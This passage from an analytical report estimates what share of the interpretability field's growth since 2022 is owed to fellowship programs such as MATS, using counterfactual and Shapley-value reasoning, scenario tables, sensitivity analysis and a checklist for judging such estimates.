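programs' share = ½ × (growth with programs only − growth with neither) + ½ × (growth with both − growth with company hiring only)

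When the routes depend on each other, this credits ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35 people to the programs and ½ × 50 + ½ × 80 = 65 to company hiring. When they compete, it credits ½ × 80 + ½ × 10 = 45 to the programs and 55 to company hiring.

| | Programs, by removal | Programs, by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Routes depend on each other | 50% | 35% |
| Routes compete | 10% | 45% |

The two methods rank the cases in opposite orders. For a funder who wants to know how much smaller the field would be without the programs, the right figure is the counterfactual share, which is calculated by removing them. The Shapley value would credit competing programs with 45% of the growth, although the field would have lost only 10% of it without them. It is better suited to purposes such as dividing credit among several funders so that their shares don't add up to more than the total.

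The routes into the field probably depend on each other in some ways and compete in others. Employers rely on fellowships to observe candidates, which suggests dependence, while the large surplus of junior applicants suggests competition. The balance may have shifted toward competition as the programs grew.

Adding universities as a third route makes the calculation harder, because three routes can be added in six orders and form eight combinations, from none to all three. An analyst can assume zero growth with no routes and observe growth with all three in the real field, but still has to guess the growth for the other six combinations.

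The Shapley value also depends on how the routes are grouped. If growth requires both companies and programs, each gets half the credit. If the analyst instead lists MATS and ARENA separately, and growth requires both of them as well as the companies, each of the three gets a third. This regrouping alone raises the programs' combined credit from 50% to 67%.

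## A worked estimate and its range

Each input to the estimate below is measured (counted from records), self-reported (supplied by a program or its graduates) or assumed. Most of the important inputs are assumed, so the results illustrate the method and are not findings.

### A check that fails

MATS had supported 446 fellows by January 2026, and said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. The MATS website now gives 75%. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of presentations featured interpretability. Multiplying these figures should give the number of fellows in the field:

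446 × 75% × 52% = 174 people

446 × 80% × 52% = 186 people

However, the ten interpretability organizations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had only 122 FTEs. One program can't have supplied about 1.5 times the field's entire workforce.

Part of the problem is that the two totals cover different people. The 122 excludes interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, most academics and all independent researchers, while the 174 to 186 includes fellows from all of these groups. Independent researchers alone could make a large difference, since they were a third of the 18 fellows MATS reached after its spring 2024 extension.

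The other problem is that the 52% describes one cohort's projects, and the share later fell. A year later, 24 of the applicants to mentor at MATS, or about 28%, worked on interpretability. Ryan Kidd gave 26% for the program in January 2026. The 28% describes would-be mentors, not fellows, but it fits the decline.

Correcting only one of these errors gives a total that is possible but hard to believe, so an estimate can pass this check and still be badly wrong. With 26% instead of 52%, the 87 to 93 fellows make up 71% to 76% of a field of 122. With the highest count of the field, 289 FTEs, the original 174 to 186 fellows make up 60% to 64%.

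### One definition, one date, one list

Fixing this estimate properly would require a list of everyone who worked in interpretability at the end of 2025, with the date each person entered the field and any program they had attended before that. The participation share could then be counted directly from the list. Without one, the best substitute is to remove from the MATS total anyone the count of the field would exclude.

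The calculation uses 130 FTEs for the field's growth between 2022 and 2025, which is in the lower half of the 90 to 205 range. This figure covers interpretability in and around AI safety organizations, so the calculation must count only fellows who fit that definition.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows | 446 | 446 | 446 | Measured, by MATS |
| Working in AI safety | 75% | 75% | 80% | Self-reported |
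| Did an interpretability project | 26% | 39% | 39% | Partly measured |
| Still work on interpretability | 50% | 75% | 100% | Assumed |
| Entered after 2022, and not before MATS | 85% | 85% | 85% | Assumed |
| In a post that the count covers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Assumed, from 18 fellows |
| Fellows in the growth | 25 | 55 | 79 | Calculated |
| Share of growth of 130 | 19% | 43% | 61% | Calculated |

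The 39% is a weighted average. About 217 fellows attended the cohorts up to winter 2023–24, and 229 attended later ones. If 52% of the earlier group and 27% of the later group did interpretability projects, the average is 39%. This assumes that the cohorts before winter 2023–24 resembled that one.

The 85% figure excludes the around 8% of all fellows who attended in 2022, since they could already be in the baseline, and another 7% assumed to have worked in interpretability before they joined MATS.

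The placement rate may be too high. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), doubts that much more than 80% of fellows across all the late-stage fellowships stay in AI safety, and sees several reasons the share could be lower. If non-respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the placement rate would be 57%, and the middle share would fall from 43% to 32%.

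The dates don't match perfectly either, because the 75% describes alumni in autumn 2026, not at the end of 2025. MATS also says that about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, so many fellows from the summer 2025 cohort were probably still in the program at the end of 2025. Strictly, those fellows had not yet joined the field unless they were in it before the program.

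However, the calculation leaves out everyone who attended ARENA, SPAR or another program but never MATS, which lowers the shares. Since the errors run in both directions and their sizes are unknown, rounding the three shares to 20%, 40% and 60% loses no meaningful precision.

### Three cases

The basic formula turns each participation share into a counterfactual share.

| | Low | Middle | High | Kind |
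|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation share | 20% | 40% | 60% | Calculated above |
| Would have entered anyway | 80% | 50% | 30% | Assumed |
| Replaced | 50% | 25% | 0% | Assumed |
| Counterfactual share, without spillovers | 2% | 15% | 42% | Calculated |
| People missing without the programs, out of 130 | 3 | 20 | 55 | Calculated |

For the middle case, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15.

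The 30% in the high case has some support. Between 24% and 37% of the winter 2023–24 fellows expected to do alignment research that winter if MATS didn't exist. Others would presumably have started later, so the chance of entering eventually is unlikely to be much below 30%, although some who planned to do research might have given up.

The 80% assumes that selection explains most of the programs' success, and it has no comparable support. Żurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 30% of respondents to the MATS alumni survey would have attended without a stipend. Both facts make a high figure plausible, but they don't establish it. The 50% in the middle case is only a value between the other two.

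The replacement estimate has the weakest basis. MATS Research found that employers were extremely selective, but the middle case still uses only 25% for replacement because many of the other candidates would never have trained without the programs.

Zero replacement is a limit, since it requires that no employer could have found anyone else. If employers would have filled 20% of the posts with other people, the high case falls from 42% to 34%. If they would have filled 80%, the low case falls from 2% to under 1%.

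### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Values tried | Counterfactual share | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation share | 20% to 60% | 7.5% to 22.5% | 3 |
| Would have entered anyway | 80% to 30% | 6% to 21% | 3.5 |
| Replaced | 50% to 0% | 10% to 20% | 2 |
| Replaced, wider range | 80% to 0% | 4% to 20% | 5 |

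The formula is a product, so the ratios in the last column multiply. With the narrower range for replacement, 3 × 3.5 × 2 = 21, which is the ratio of the high case (42%) to the low case (2%). The chance of entering anyway contributes most to that spread, but replacement contributes most if its wider range is used. Which factor matters most therefore depends on how wide a range the analyst thinks plausible for replacement, which nobody has measured.

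Some kinds of data would narrow the estimate more than others. Even if a complete list of names established that the participation share was 40%, the counterfactual share could still be anywhere from 4% to 28%. If a study of near-miss applicants also established that the chance of entering anyway was 50%, the range would shrink to between 10% and 20%. Only evidence from employers could narrow it further.

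The programs' share of growth also depends on the estimated size of the field. The 55 fellows in the middle column are 62% of growth if the field grew by 90 FTEs, but 27% if it grew by 205. With the other middle values, the counterfactual share would be 23% or 10%. Without the programs, the field would have about 21 fewer people in either case, because that number depends on the graduates and not on how many others joined. A funder who wants to know how many researchers a program added can therefore avoid much of the argument about who belongs to the field.

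The low and high cases are also less likely than the middle one because each needs three extreme values at once. Three inputs with three values each can combine in 27 ways. Nineteen of these give a counterfactual share between 5% and 25%, and only one gives 42%. The median is 10.5%, below the middle case, because one small factor pulls a product down however large the others are. These counts aren't probabilities, since nothing shows that the 27 combinations are equally likely.

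Some combinations of these inputs are probably more likely than others. Żurek points out that if a fellowship admits people with little commitment to AI safety, fewer of them may stay, but the fellowship has more room to change what they do. A program with a high placement rate may thus have many graduates who would have entered anyway. The high case assumes a large participation share and a small chance of entering anyway, which is probably the less likely combination.

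### Arriving early, in person-years

Acceleration gets a separate line because it adds time in the field, not permanent members. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* also counts in time, measuring the benefits of several student programs in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". Adjusting for quality requires more assumptions, however, and one reader who searched the model's files for the source of a tenfold factor found every ability setting equal to one. The person-years below are not adjusted for quality.

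The closest evidence for *d*, the time gained per person, is about publications. In the MATS alumni survey, 10% of respondents reported a gain of more than six months and 14% a gain of one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half, the average across both groups is about half a year. Spread over all respondents, it is 1.4 months.

With *d* at half a year, the three cases give:

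| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program graduates in the growth | 26 | 52 | 78 |
| Of these, would have entered anyway | 21 | 26 | 23 |
| Person-years from arriving early | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Person-years from people who would otherwise be missing | 4 | 29 | 82 |

The last row assumes people entered at a steady rate over the three years, so that by the end of 2025 they had spent an average of a year and a half in the field.

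The gain from acceleration is about the same across the cases, because a program can speed up more graduates when more of them would have entered the field anyway. In the low case, this gain is more than twice the gain from added researchers. If MATS's main aim is speed, as Kidd says, a counterfactual share of 2% would leave out most of what the program achieved.

These gains could easily be smaller. If *d* is 1.4 months, early arrival adds three person-years in the middle case instead of 13. Early arrival also adds little to the field's size. At the end of 2025, the middle case has only about four people in the field who would have arrived later without a program.

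### Adding spillovers

MATS names Leap Labs among the start-ups its alumni co-founded. Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research also have a founder from MATS, which brings the total to four interpretability organizations. Leap had five FTEs according to the 2023 list of research agendas, and the other three had 12 combined in 2025. Subtracting one full-time MATS founder at each leaves up to 13 possible spillovers, or fewer if some of these people attended a program themselves.

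In the low case, all 13 would have worked in interpretability anyway, so the share stays at 2%. In the middle case, half of the 13 would otherwise have worked on something else. This adds 6.5 people, or five percentage points of the growth of 130 people, and raises the share from 15% to 20%. In the high case, all 13 would have worked on something else, which adds ten points and raises the share to 52%.

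These additions cover only jobs at four small organizations. They leave out people who entered the field because of a graduate's paper or software, whom nobody has counted. An analyst who adds a figure for them should show it on its own line, since a large guess could outweigh the rest of the estimate.

### Judging someone else's estimate

An estimate without a comparison group or evidence on replacement can still be a good measure of participation, as long as its author doesn't present it as the programs' effect. Flaws in the definition, dates or denominator are more serious because they also make the participation share unreliable.

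| Check | What to ask | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Do the graduates and the field meet the same definition of interpretability? | Any job in AI safety passes for one in interpretability. |
| Dates | Do both counts start and end at the same time? | People still in a program, or hired in 2026, count toward growth to 2025. |
| Denominator | Is it a share of graduates, of the field or of its growth? | The same 55 people are 12% of 446 fellows and 43% of growth of 130. |
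| Response rate | How many people did the survey miss, and did anyone look up a sample of them? | With 46% responding, a reported 78% could be anything from 36% to 90%. |
| Double counting | Did someone match names across programs and cohorts? | Several programs claim one person. In the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, each person could credit four influences. |
| Comparison group | What happened to similar people who did not attend? | Careful selection looks like good training. |
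| Replacement | What would employers have done without these graduates? | A graduate who takes a post from an equally good newcomer counts as growth. |
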